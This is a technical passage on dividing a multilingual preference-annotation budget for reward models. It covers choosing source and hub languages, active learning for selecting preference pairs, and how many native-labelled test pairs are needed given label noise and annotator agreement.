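The split computed from a small pilot is unstable. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, and used the fitted curves to choose the split that would minimise the error in the worse-served genre. They repeated this ten times with different reviews, and the recommended share for one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%. The recommended splits still gave a lower error in the worse-served genre, on average, than an even split or a split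 by population, without raising the overall error.

Transfer between languages may be even harder to estimate from little data. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports that its pretraining law predicted losses poorly below 25 billion tokens, because the relationships between languages were unstable at that scale. Nobody has established how many preference pairs a stable estimate would need.

A developer can test a computed split on pilot data before paying for it. If a pilot has 1,000 pairs in each of three languages, the developer can compute the best split of 1,000 pairs in total, draw them from the pilot in those proportions, and train a reward model on them. The developer can then train another on 1,000 pairs drawn evenly from the three languages, and repeat both with fresh draws. If the computed split doesn't do better on the chosen goal, the developer has little reason to prefer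 it for the full purchase.

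## How can languages be chosen when transfer has not been measured?

A developer without transfer measurements can choose languages using facts it can look up, such as how closely two languages are related and how much text in each the base model was trained on. These facts indicate fairly well which of two choices is better, but they are poor at predicting how accurate a model will be in a new language. The developer can also use active learning, which means buying a few preference pairs in every language and then using the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to buy next. Active learning has worked in experiments on other tasks, though much of the benefit came from training one model on all the languages together.

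### Ranking source languages by their features

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built LangRank, a program that ranks possible source languages for a given target. Some of its features, taken from the public database URIEL, measure how far apart the languages are on the family tree and on the map, and how much their grammar and sounds differ. The others describe the datasets, such as how many words the two languages share and how much more data the source has than the target.

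To train LangRank, the researchers first had to measure transfer between every pair of languages. For translation into English, this meant training a model for each of the 2,862 combinations of source and target among 54 languages. They then fitted 100 small decision trees to reproduce the resulting rankings. To test LangRank, they left out one language at a time from the fitting and had LangRank recommend sources for it.

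They scored the top three recommendations with a measure called NDCG@3. The truly best source has a relevance γ of 10, the second best 9, and so on down to 0 for everything below tenth place. The recommendation in position i earns

(2^γ − 1) / log2(i + 1)

and the score is the total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. For Azerbaijani, LangRank recommended Turkish, Persian and Hungarian, which were really first, third and fourth, for a score of 0.85. Recommending the second, third and fourth best would have scored only 0.50, so the measure depends heavily on putting the best language first.

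The table gives average scores out of 100. Entity linking means matching a name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base.

| Task | Best single feature | LangRank, language facts only | LangRank, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 29.2 (shared word pieces) | 32.6 | 51.1 |
| Entity linking | 50.9 (family tree) | 58.1 | 63.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 15.7 (distance on the map) | 16.6 | 28.9 |
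| Grammatical parsing | 52.3 (shared words) | 59.6 | 65.0 |

The version that uses only language facts matters most here because it works before anyone has collected data. It beat each feature used alone on all four tasks, though only narrowly in translation and tagging.

LangRank did badly on languages unlike those it was trained on. In entity linking, it ranked the best source language first for seven of nine target languages but failed on Telugu and Uyghur. For Telugu, it recommended Amharic, Oromo and Malay, when the best sources were Hindi, Punjabi and Marathi. Lin, Chen and colleagues blame these failures on the small number of languages in the entity-linking dataset.

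These experiments also predate the large multilingual models that developers now turn into reward models. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) argues that fixed facts about languages can't fully describe how a particular model represents them. For example, a source language that is ideal in theory is useless if the model can't encode its script. Newer methods therefore compare the model's internal representations of each language. This requires access to the model and some unlabelled text.

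*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which choosing the source language by a simple measure of its distance from the target language worked significantly better than defaulting to English. But Wu and colleagues found no feature of grammar or sound that reliably predicted transfer between reward models.

Adding cultural features might improve this kind of ranking for preference data. *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020) adds measures of cultural similarity for tasks that depend on how people use language, and proposes using the ranking to decide which language to annotate next. Tone and politeness also depend on how people use language, so the idea fits chat pairs better than mathematics.

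### Predicting accuracy from pretraining data

A ranking of sources doesn't show how well a model will do in each target. Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, tried to predict the score itself from four features:

- the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in the target language
- how common the target's grammatical features are in the pretraining text as a whole
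- how many word pieces the source and target share
- how much their grammar differs

The second feature covers cases like Yoruba, which counts in twenties. Few languages in the pretraining text count this way, so a model may handle Yoruba numbers badly.

The researchers trained mBERT and XLM-R on one source language at a time and tested them on many target languages. They fitted decision trees to the scores, then predicted scores for languages left out of the fitting. The table shows the average error for XLM-R and the error from guessing the average of the known scores. Inference here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

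| Task | Error for a known language | Error for a new language | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.5 points | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Finding names | 8.6 | 12.9 | 12.5 |

For a new language, the predictor was hardly better than the average. It did somewhat better when the training data mixed several sources, and much better when it only had to compare two options. Given two training mixes for a new language, it picked the better one 90–96% of the time. Given one mix and two target languages, one of them new, it identified which would score higher 96–98% of the time. These rates are surprisingly high for a predictor with such large errors, and may partly reflect options that were far apart in score. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using these comparisons to decide where to add training data.

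The inference results are probably the most relevant to preferences, because both tasks depend on meaning. In those results, the amount of pretraining text accounted for 83–92% of the predictor's total feature importance, and the choice of source language made little difference. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found for reward models. If preferences behave the same way, developers should focus less on finding the ideal source language and more on identifying target languages with too little text in the base model's pretraining data.

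Many developers of base models don't publish how much text they used in each language. The 0-to-5 scale of digital resources is a weak substitute for those figures. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024) finds that the scale's correlation with pretraining data was 0.52 for mBERT but only 0.18 for GPT-3.

### Picking a few hubs

If the budget is too small for every language, a developer can annotate a few hub languages and rely on transfer for the rest. Good hubs help many targets and don't duplicate one another. With a predicted benefit b(s, t) from source s to target t, and a weight w_t for each target, the value of a set of hubs is

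value = w_1·(largest b(s, 1) among the hubs) + … + w_L·(largest b(s, L) among the hubs)

The developer starts with the hub that has the highest value per unit of cost, then repeatedly adds the language that raises the value most per unit of cost. The table below uses invented figures, assumes equal weights and prices, and counts the benefit of a language's own data as 1.

| Possible hub | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil | Telugu | Portuguese | Total |
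|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Marathi | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Tamil | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Hindi is the first hub. The second should be Tamil, because adding it to Hindi gains 0.9, while adding Marathi, which has the next-highest total, gains only 0.2.

This rule assumes that a target learns only from its best hub. The greedy method of Khanuja and colleagues adds up gains from measured curves, which assumes that every source helps independently. The actual gain from several sources is probably between the largest single gain and the sum of all the gains.

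Some languages are poor hubs, however important they are. In part-of-speech tagging, training XLM-R on Japanese, Chinese or Korean helped almost no other language. Japanese also gained little from training on other languages, so a developer who wanted good results in Japanese would have had to pay for Japanese data.

LangRank's published rankings cover other tasks, and the ATLAS transfer matrix covers pretraining, so neither directly measures how preference data transfers between languages. A developer could build its own predictor of these benefits from machine-translated preference pairs. Twenty reward models, each trained on one language and tested on all 20, would give 400 results without any new human judgements. However, poor translation into a language would make it look like a worse hub than it is.

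### One model that divides its own budget

Active learning needs no forecast of transfer. It starts with a small labelled set, trains a model, and labels next whatever that model finds most uncertain. Moniz, Patra and Gormley (2022), in *On Efficiently Acquiring Annotations for Multilingual Models*, used it to divide a budget among languages on three tasks, none of which involved preferences:

- judging whether Amazon reviews in English, French, German and Japanese are positive
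- finding names in English, Spanish, German and Dutch
- parsing sentences in English, Spanish, German, Dutch and Japanese

They compared three ways of dividing a labeling budget: splitting it equally among separate models for each language, using it all on one language with zero-shot transfer to the others, and training one joint model for all languages. They tested each with random selection and with active learning. They collected labels in four equal rounds, each covering 300 reviews, about 10,000 words for name-finding, or about 17,500 words for parsing. The first round was random. For reviews, active learning then chose those where the model's prediction had the lowest probability. For the other tasks, it used the average log probability per word.

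All the models started from mBERT. The table averages the scores over the four rounds and all test languages, with random selection first and active learning second.

| Task | Separate models | All budget on English | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | 67.7, 69.3 | 71.9, 72.9 | 73.8, 74.0 |
| Names (F1) | 75.1, 77.3 | 71.3, 72.1 | 79.1, 80.5 |
| Parsing (share of correct labelled links) | 78.0, 77.8 | 67.2, 67.5 | 77.8, 79.7 |

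Separate models did worst on reviews, probably because splitting 300 reviews four ways leaves each model only 75 in the first round. Replacing them with a joint model raised accuracy by 6 points, and active learning then added 0.2. For names, the two gains were 4.0 and 1.4. Active learning mattered more than joint training only in parsing. A developer should therefore pool its languages in one model first and treat active learning as a refinement.

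Averaging over rounds slightly understates the benefit of active learning, because it can't help in the first round. In the last round of name-finding, the joint model averaged 83.4 with active learning and 81.0 without it. With active learning, the model had reached 80.6 after two rounds, nearly matching the score that random selection achieved with twice as many labels.

In name-finding, the joint model at first selected more English than random selection would have, then shifted towards German and Spanish, where its scores were furthest below what it could achieve with all the data. By the end, every language was at 94–97% of its full-data score. The shift resulted from the model's uncertainty about individual sentences, not from an instruction to even out these shortfalls.

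Active learning in one language sometimes helped others too. Choosing uncertain German reviews instead of random ones raised the average over all four languages by 1.8 points. Moniz and colleagues suggest that uncertain examples are hard for reasons that don't depend on the language. Results were mixed for parsing, which depends more on each language's grammar.

All the languages in these experiments have plenty of digital text, and the researchers assumed that every word or review cost the same. Neither condition would hold for a budget that includes Tamil and Korean.

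### Scoring the value of a preference pair

For preference data, a developer has to decide which unlabelled pairs are worth an annotator's time. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tried two scores with Direct Preference Optimization. The first, predictive entropy, measures how unsure the language model is about what to write:

entropy(x) ≈ −(log p(y_1 | x) + … + log p(y_N | x)) / N

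Here y_1 to y_N are answers that the model writes to prompt x, and N was 8. Entropy is high when the model could have answered in many ways. It doesn't measure uncertainty about which answer people prefer.

The second score, preference certainty, is the size of the difference between the two answers' implied rewards:

certainty = |r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)|, where r(x, y) = β·log(p_now(y | x) / p_start(y | x))

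An answer's reward r is high if training has made that answer more likely than it was at the start. Muldrew and colleagues picked pairs with large differences in r between the two answers, hoping to find those that the model was confidently getting wrong. Each pair's training step has a weight of σ(r of the worse answer − r of the better one). With a difference of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the model has the order wrong and 0.12 if it has it right.

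This reasoning has a gap. A pair with no difference in reward always has a weight of 0.5, so pairs the model is certain about produce larger steps on average only if the model gets more than half of them wrong. The method may have worked for another reason, for example because answers with very different rewards are easier to judge.

Selecting by certainty gave modest gains. The experiments used GPT-4 as the annotator, models of about 800 million parameters, and batches of 128 labels. On film reviews, the win rate with 256 labels was 82% for certainty, 76% for random selection and 74% for entropy. With 768 labels, certainty led random selection by only two points. On summaries of Reddit posts, certainty reached 60% with 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection. The first batch showed no clear difference, because the model had not yet learned anything about preferences.

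Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, derived a score from the Bradley–Terry model instead. A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features by a list of weights. Let d be the difference between the two answers' feature lists, and p the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. The information that the pair's label would provide about the weights is

information = p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ

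The outer product d·dᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is d_i·d_j, so it shows which features the model could learn about from the pair. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5 and the model can't predict the choice. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. A pair is therefore most informative when the two answers are very different and the model is unsure which will be chosen.

Information from different pairs adds up. If M is the total from the pairs already labelled, the method chooses new pairs that make the determinant of M as large as possible, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights. (Adding a small constant to M's diagonal keeps the determinant above zero at the start.) By a standard result in linear algebra, one new pair raises the logarithm of the determinant by

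gain = log(1 + p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d)

Suppose a reward model has two features, one for factual accuracy and one for Korean politeness. Past English labels have made M a diagonal matrix with entries 100 for accuracy and 1 for politeness. The model is equally unsure about two response pairs, giving each response an even chance of being preferred. Labeling the pair that differs by one unit of accuracy raises the determinant of M from 100 to 100.25. Labeling the pair that differs by one unit of politeness raises it from 100 to 125, so the politeness pair is far more valuable.

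Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts, using features from three open models with two to eight billion parameters. Maximising the determinant gave better and more stable results than the other methods, including choosing comparisons with the smallest or largest reward differences, and it worked better with smaller batches. But the labels came from existing reward models, which are presumably more consistent than people.

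### From pair scores to languages

These scores make choosing a language a by-product of choosing pairs:

1. Collect unlabelled prompts in every language and have the language model write two answers to each.
2. Run the current reward model on each pair to get d and p.
3. Calculate the gain for each pair and divide it by the price of a judgement in that language.
4. Select the pair with the highest gain per dollar, add its expected information to M, and recalculate the other gains.
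5. Repeat until the money for this batch runs out, then count the selected pairs in each language. These counts are the order for the annotators.
6. Retrain the reward model on the new labels and start again.

In the example, the Korean politeness pair has a gain of log 1.25, or 0.22, and costs $3.10, so its gain per dollar is 0.07. A Tamil pair with a gain of 0.06 costs $0.55, so its gain per dollar is 0.11 and it should come first. At these prices, a Korean pair has to be about 5.6 times as informative as a Tamil one to match its gain per dollar. The recalculation in step 4 matters because similar pairs provide some of the same information. A second politeness pair would raise the determinant from 125 to 150, an increase of 20%, compared with 25% for the first.

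The determinant has no place for the developer's goal, because it treats uncertainty about every feature alike. To favour certain languages, the developer can collect typical pairs from each target and choose labels that reduce uncertainty about those. For a target pair with feature difference u, the uncertainty is uᵀM⁻¹u, and labelling a pair with difference d lowers it by

p(1 − p)·(uᵀM⁻¹d)² / (1 + p(1 − p)·dᵀM⁻¹d)

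A Korean chat pair that differs by one unit in both features has an uncertainty of 1.01, and labelling the politeness pair lowers it to 0.81. The same label doesn't change the uncertainty about an English pair that differs only in accuracy. The developer weights these reductions by each language's importance and adds them up. The sum includes transfer automatically, because an English label reduces uncertainty in Finnish wherever pairs in the two languages depend on the same features.

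The experiments support the individual steps of this procedure better than they support the procedure as a whole. Moniz and colleagues divided a budget among languages, but not for preference annotation, and the two preference studies used English text. A developer should test the procedure on a small scale against an equal split of the money before relying on it.

### Learning which languages to sample

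Reinforcement learning involves a related choice of languages that requires no human labels. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) let a model answer each training question in several languages and learned which languages to try. A Japanese question about the Italian fashion house Ferragamo shows why this could help. The model's answers in Japanese and English gave the wrong city, but its answer in French gave the right one.

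For each question, the model writes some answers in the question's own language and others in languages drawn by a router, a table of scores for each combination of topic and language. Questions about a particular region have an additional set of scores. The probability of drawing language l is proportional to

exp((topic score for l + region score for l) / τ)

A program rates each answer by how close its meaning is to a reference answer, after correcting for the fact that similarity scores run lower for some language pairs. The router then moves its scores towards the average rating r that each language earned:

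new score = (1 − α)·old score + α·r

It starts with equal scores and lowers the temperature τ from 1.0 to 0.3, so it tries many languages at first and later concentrates on the successful ones. It also makes some draws without using the scores, so that every language can still be chosen.

The training data consisted of 4,885 existing examples in 14 languages, from *CARE* and the set by Wang and colleagues. The table gives the average over five multilingual tests for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

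| Languages of the sampled answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.64 |
| Question's language only | 30.42 |
| 25% question's language, the rest spread evenly | 31.36 |
| 75% question's language, 25% English | 31.78 |
| 25% question's language, 75% English | 31.89 |
| Learned router | 32.15 |

About half of the improvement came from training in the question's language alone, and most of the rest came from adding English answers. The learned router beat the best fixed mix by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. With two other small models, the router beat training in the question's language alone by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

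The router favours languages in which the model already answers well, because good answers make good training examples. Native speakers' judgements are usually more useful in languages where the reward model does badly, so a developer shouldn't copy this rule when buying annotations. The safeguard of starting with an even split and continuing to sample every language still applies.

### When uncertainty misleads

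High uncertainty doesn't always mean that labels will help. A base model trained on little Tamil text may represent Tamil answers so poorly that its reward scores are close to guesses. Active learning would keep selecting Tamil pairs for annotation, although the remedy is more Tamil text or a better base model. Predictive entropy is especially risky here because it adds up log probabilities over the whole answer, so long answers and badly modelled languages both raise it, regardless of which answers people prefer. The information score also needs good features, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

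Disagreement among annotators causes a similar problem. If Korean speakers split evenly between a formal and a friendly reply, the correct prediction is p = 0.5, and a method that selects only close calls will keep selecting such pairs indefinitely. The information score is less vulnerable to this, since in the two-feature example, after 100 politeness pairs, another would raise the determinant by only about 1%. The developer could also have several annotators label a small sample to find out which types of prompt divide people, and then stop buying pairs of those types.

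The opposite failure, in which the reward model is confident but wrong, is harder to notice. A model that learned from English data to overrate long answers may make the same mistake with high confidence in every language. At p = 0.95, p(1 − p) is about 0.05, a fifth of its maximum, so selecting pairs by information score tends to miss the ones that would correct the mistake. Selecting high-certainty pairs could find some of them, but many of the labels would only confirm predictions that were already correct. Choosing a share of each batch at random is a simpler protection. If the mistake affects a tenth of all pairs, 200 random pairs will include about 20 examples of it.

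Recruitment limits how quickly a developer can act on any of these scores. Retraining the small reward networks in Shen and colleagues' experiments took a few minutes, but a vendor can't replace Finnish annotators with Tamil ones within a day. The developer can therefore revise the split only between batches, and it needs to order a minimum amount of work in each language to keep trained annotators available. This minimum also ensures that languages the model wrongly treats as solved still receive some annotation.

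With $40,000 for Tamil, Gujarati, Finnish and Korean, for instance, a developer could buy annotations in four batches of $10,000 and divide the first equally. In each later batch, it could spend $1,000 per language on randomly chosen pairs, enough for about 1,800 in Tamil or 320 in Korean at the earlier labour costs. It would allocate the other $6,000 according to scores per dollar. If accuracy in a language hasn't risen after two batches, the developer should cut that language back to the $1,000 minimum, however uncertain the model remains.

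## How much of the budget must go to testing?

Testing takes a roughly fixed number of judgements in each language, however much a developer spends on training. In the earlier example of $40,000 for Tamil, Gujarati, Finnish and Korean, a test set that can detect a 3-point improvement in each language would cost about $6,600 in labour, or a sixth of the budget. The same test set would take two-thirds of a $10,000 budget.

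### Why the labels must be native

Comparing two ways to divide the budget requires measuring the reward model's accuracy in each language on pairs labelled by speakers of that language. Translated tests such as M-RewardBench cost almost nothing, but they reuse the labels from the English originals.

A reward model might learn from Korean judgements which verb endings suit which listener, but this knowledge won't raise its score on translated pairs and may even lower it. A translated test therefore makes Korean judgements look less useful than they are. It also favours reward models trained on the same translator's output.

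Ideally, different people should label the training and test pairs. If the same three annotators label both, a reward model that has learned their quirks will look more accurate than it is.

### How many pairs a test needs

If a reward model has accuracy A on n independent test pairs, the standard error of that figure is

SE = √(A·(1 − A) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2 percentage points with 400 test pairs and 1 point with 1,600. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured 80% on 400 pairs has an interval of roughly 76–84%.

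Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both judge the same ones, because some pairs are easy or hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference pair by pair for this reason. When two reward models prefer different answers, exactly one of them matches the label. Let d be the share of pairs on which they disagree, and δ the difference in their accuracy. The number of pairs needed is about

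n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·(d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The term d − δ² is the variance of the difference on a single pair.

If the models disagree on 15% of pairs and their accuracies differ by 3 points, one model alone is right on 9% of pairs and the other alone on 6%. The developer then needs 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,300 pairs per language, which is about 30,000 for 23 languages. With a separate set of pairs for each model, and accuracies of 80% and 83%, the developer would need about 5,250 pairs per language.

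The table keeps d at 15% and uses the earlier labour costs for three annotators per pair. It assumes that every label is right.

| Difference to detect | Pairs per language | Labour, Korean | Labour, Tamil | Pairs for 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | $36,500 | $6,500 | 271,000 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | $9,100 | $1,600 | 67,500 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | $4,000 | $700 | 30,000 |
| 5 points | 460 | $1,400 | $250 | 10,600 |
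| 10 points | 110 | $340 | $60 | 2,500 |

Detecting a small gain can cost about two-thirds as much as producing it. In the invented learning curve, going from 1,000 to 4,000 Korean training pairs costs $9,300 and adds 2.4 points. Detecting that gain takes about 2,000 test pairs, which cost $6,300. The two curves that a pilot couldn't tell apart differ by 1.1 points at 4,000 training pairs, and detecting that difference would take about 9,700 test pairs.

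Testing many languages also produces false alarms. With 23 comparisons at the 5% significance level, a developer should expect about one apparent difference even if none exists. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm below 5% would raise the requirement to about 2,500 pairs per language.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A reward model appears to be right when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If a share ε of labels is wrong at random, then

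measured accuracy = A·(1 − ε) + (1 − A)·ε = ε + A·(1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.15, a true accuracy of 90% in English appears as 78%, and 80% in Finnish appears as 71%, which shrinks the 10-point gap to 7 points. A 3-point difference between two models shrinks to 2.1 points, so detecting it takes about 2,700 pairs instead of 1,300.

Label noise is more misleading when it differs between languages. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy is 85% in both Finnish and Tamil, but 5% of the Finnish test labels are wrong and 20% of the Tamil ones. Measured accuracy is 81.5% in Finnish and 71% in Tamil, where even a perfect model would score only 80%. A developer would conclude that Tamil needs more training data, although the model is equally good in both languages.

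The same noise also makes gains look smaller than they are. A true gain of 5 points would appear as 4.5 in Finnish and 3 in Tamil, so the developer might first spend too much on Tamil and then decide that Tamil data doesn't help.

Having two people label some of the pairs gives an estimate of ε. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 80% then implies that about 11% of labels are wrong, and the developer can correct the measured accuracy:

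A = (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

A perfect model would match 89% of these labels. A model that agrees with annotators only about as often as they agree with one another, as *MENLO*'s trained judge did, may therefore still have room to improve.

### How much annotators agree

Published agreement rates vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60–75% the paper cites for comparison. If the errors are independent, 60% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 28%, and 80% agreement to about 11%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats error rates from 5% to 38% as realistic.

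Agreement figures for individual languages are harder to find. *I play of the cello* (2026), a test of whether models carry constructions from one language into another, reports agreement between 74% and 98%, depending on the language and on how it groups the labels. Each sample had only 50 sentence pairs, so a language's figure could easily be several points off. The judgements were also about phrasing rather than whole answers.

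That study also reports Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On one set of Japanese pairs, annotators had high agreement about which sentence was better, but kappa was zero. The first annotator had chosen only examples that favoured the native construction, so that annotator's labels were all the same and the agreement was no higher than expected by chance. A low kappa can therefore come from the choice of test pairs rather than from careless annotators.

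Filtering also affects measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.857 for their multilingual pairs and 0.894–0.897 for the other three parts of their dataset, but only after removing outlying judgements and pairs with large disagreements. They don't report the 13 languages separately. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds agreement of only 0.389 and 0.268 in two other preference datasets.

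*IndoPref* (2025), the Indonesian dataset, reports Krippendorff's alpha instead, at 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. None of these figures shows whether Indonesian labels are cleaner than Korean ones. To find out, a developer needs to measure agreement in each language with the same instructions and before any filtering.

### One label or several?

When comparing two models, it is usually a waste of money to pay three people to label each test pair and take the majority, as developers often do. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many pairs gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. A numerical search over billions of settings suggests that the same holds for small budgets.

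If each annotator is wrong 15% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time. This makes the measured difference between two models about 1.25 times as large as with one annotator. But labeling three times as many pairs once each for the same money helps more, because it divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73. The table shows what is needed to detect a true difference of 3 points.

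| | One label per pair | Three labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels after voting | 15% | 6% |
| Apparent difference | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Pairs needed | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| Judgements needed | 2,700 | 5,100 |
| Labour, Korean | $2,750 | $5,200 |
| Labour, all four languages | $6,600 | $12,500 |

With these numbers, three labels per pair become cheaper than one when obtaining a pair costs more than about 2.5 times as much as judging it, for example if a Korean speaker needs over five minutes to write the prompt. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for measuring a model's exact accuracy. This exception applies to the English gap, because noise in two languages doesn't cancel out. A few hundred pairs with two labels each would give a rough estimate of ε, and the rest could have one label.

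Another exception is when label errors favour the worse model, as they might if it had learned the test annotators' habits.

Other research mostly supports collecting one label per item when the goal is to rank systems. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more items were better for metrics that count wins, but more ratings per item were better for metrics that measure the size of errors. Reward accuracy is closer to counting wins, because it counts correct choices.

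Even when each pair gets only one label, the labels should come from many people. If three Tamil speakers label all 2,700 pairs, the result depends heavily on their tastes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raises the budget needed for a reliable result. On one toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

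For training, single labels also look better in most cases. By the earlier rule of thumb, three pairs with one label each are worth 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 clean labels, while one pair with a majority label is worth about 0.77. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times, on other tasks. According to Dorner and Hardt, it found that single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels, although an older study of decision trees favoured repeated labels when noise was high.

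Random errors also do less damage to a reward model's accuracy than one might expect. They pull its predicted probabilities towards 50% but needn't change which answer it ranks first. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models tolerated a considerable share of flipped labels. The highest share it tested was at least 30%.

Accuracy may not reveal all the harm from noisy labels. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found in simulations that label noise was the main cause of overoptimisation, in which further training against a reward model makes answers worse. Without added noise, answers kept improving.

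Good labels become more worthwhile as the budget grows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10 on five classification tasks. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, and good labels alone were best above $1,024, when the developer could buy enough of them to nearly finish training. Preference training probably needs far more examples than these tasks to reach that point.

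### Ways to make testing cheaper

The largest saving comes from labelling only the pairs on which two reward models disagree. If both score the same answer higher, the label can't change the difference in their accuracy. A developer could run both models on 2,700 unlabelled Korean pairs and send annotators only the 15% on which the models disagree, about 400 pairs. At one judgement each, this costs about $410, or about $1,000 for all four languages.

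The saving from labelling only pairs on which two models disagree depends on having plenty of unlabelled prompts. These pairs may also be harder for people to judge, which would raise the error rate and the number of pairs needed. The labels can't be used to measure how accurate either model is, or to settle a comparison with a third model that disagrees on other pairs. A developer that wants to track learning curves still needs a general test set.

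Averaging over languages saves money when one decision covers them all. A total of 1,300 pairs, or about 57 per language, is enough to find out whether a new base model improves average accuracy across 23 languages by 3 points. This figure holds only if the prompts are independent. Miller analysed MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten language versions, and found a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for the repeated questions, compared with 0.86 when all 2,500 were treated as independent. Translating the same prompts into more languages therefore adds less precision than writing the same number of new prompts.

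To decide on each language separately, a developer can partially pool results by moving each language's estimate towards the average of a related group. The language's own result gets a weight of v / (v + SE²), where v is the variance of true gains within the group and SE is the standard error of the language's measured gain. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 1.9 points. If true gains in the group have a standard deviation of 1 point, the language's own result gets a weight of 21%. Pooling makes the estimates steadier but can hide a language that differs from its group, and related languages don't always benefit from the same data.

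Testing should be most precise where the result could change a purchase. If a developer will buy Finnish judgements only if they add at least 10 points in chat, about 110 correctly labelled chat pairs may be enough. If it will buy them regardless, testing beforehand is pointless. Stopping early when a difference looks clear also saves money, but checking repeatedly at the ordinary 5% threshold makes false alarms more likely. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) studies how these stopping rules and the tolerance for small differences affect the number of labels needed.

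A developer can use the same pilot data for training and testing through cross-validation. With 1,000 pilot pairs, the developer can divide them into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been tested once. The accuracy estimate then uses all 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points at 80% accuracy, and all the pairs remain available for training. The developer still needs fresh pairs to test the final reward model.

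Averaging repeated answers can also reduce the number of test pairs needed for a generative reward model, because its verdict on a pair can change from run to run. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, averaging four answers per question halves the variance, so 650 pairs with four answers each give the same precision as 1,300 pairs with one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired analysis and averaging, which in controlled experiments can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. Averaging doesn't help with a classifier reward model, which gives the same score every time.

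### What accuracy doesn't measure

An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee good answers from the language model trained with it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They used each in turn as a substitute for human preferences and the others to improve a language model. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the quality of the final answers was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to answers of quite different quality.

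They also found that accuracy was often less informative when the test prompts differed from those used later. A Korean test should therefore contain the kinds of requests Korean users make. For the same annotation budget, comparing more than two answers per prompt gave a better prediction with best-of-n, but no significant benefit with reinforcement learning. A developer should keep some money for native speakers to compare the trained model's answers directly.

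Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model gives higher scores in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, taken from RewardBench and M-RewardBench. Four were language models that graded answers from 1 to 5, including Qwen 2.5 72B and M-Prometheus 14B. The other four were classifier reward models, including two from Skywork. The study used the worse answer from each pair because those scores varied more.

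The table shows average scores for some of the languages. The reward model scores are standardised, because each model uses its own scale.

| Language | Language models as judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

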